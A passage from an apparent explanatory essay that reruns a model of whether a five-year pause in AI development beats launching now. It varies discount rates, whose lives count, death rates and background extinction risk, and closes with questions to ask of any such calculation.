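| Living people, no discounting | 24% |
| Everyone, 3%, far more welfare after launch | 28% |
| Living people, 3%, life ten times as good | 41% |

Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a ban that could last decades. At 10%, only the first two rows support a five-year pause. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as serious as extinction. So a large share of researchers gave a probability high enough to justify the pause for the sake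 of living people alone, if safety improved by 10% a year and people didn't discount the future.

A background extinction risk counts against waiting on every view, but a risk of 0.5% a year overturns only the closest of the six verdicts, which just over 0.1% a year would also overturn. Someone who counts everyone and discounts at 0.1% a year should accept the pause unless the background risk is above about 1.85% a year. For someone who counts only living people, uses the actual death rate and doesn't discount, the limit is about 1.3% a year.

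One disagreement remains under all four changes. People who count everyone and barely discount always choose to pause, while people who count only the living, discount at 3% and expect life to become ten times as good always choose to launch. On the total view, people who discount at 0.1% and people who discount at 3% disagree under every change except faster safety progress.

With little discounting and the actual death rate, people who count future lives and people who don't both accept this pause in the original case, with faster safety progress, and with the higher background risk. They disagree when the pause achieves little, either because safety work is slow or because the danger was small to begin with. They would also disagree about a much longer pause.

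### Questions to ask of any such calculation

- **Whose lives count, and do their hopes for other people count too?** A reader of the web version of Bostrom's paper reran his model with the same 20% risk and 10% progress. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their expected life for future generations would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The five-year pause costs the average person only 2.3% of their expected life, even at Bostrom's death rate.

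- **What does the discount rate include?** An allowance for economic growth belongs only in a rate for money, and a model should not subtract the same risk twice.

- **Does the death rate suit the length of the pause?** Today's crude rate works for a few years, but a wait of several decades needs projections by age.

- **Does risk aversion apply to every way of dying?** Bostrom averages ordinary deaths into the expected length of life before he applies it, so it makes people more cautious about the launch but not about dying while they wait. In this case, his middle setting would make the pause about 1% better than launching now for living people who don't discount. Applied to each person's own lifespan, the same setting leaves the pause about 2% worse.

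- **Who has to take part for the pause to last?** In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. Even if it starts at the best time, the chance of catastrophe is 29%, or 49% with the longer takeoff. A calculation about five years of safety work is no guide to what one company can do by itself.

- **Could the pause add risk as well as remove it?** If better chips and algorithms built up during the pause and added half a percentage point to the launch risk, living people who discount at 3% would no longer gain from the pause. At the actual death rate, without discounting, it would have to add more than five points.

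- **How good does life have to become?** A calculation that doesn't state its quality ratio still assumes one, and at a 3% discount rate the verdict can depend on it.

- **What are the alternatives?** "Launch now" in the tables means only that launching now is better than waiting exactly five years. For living people who don't discount, the best wait at Bostrom's death rate is eight months. With 30% safety progress, even those who expect life to become ten times as good should wait about 16 months. And someone who counts everyone at 0.1% should regard five years as far too short, because their best wait is 29 years.
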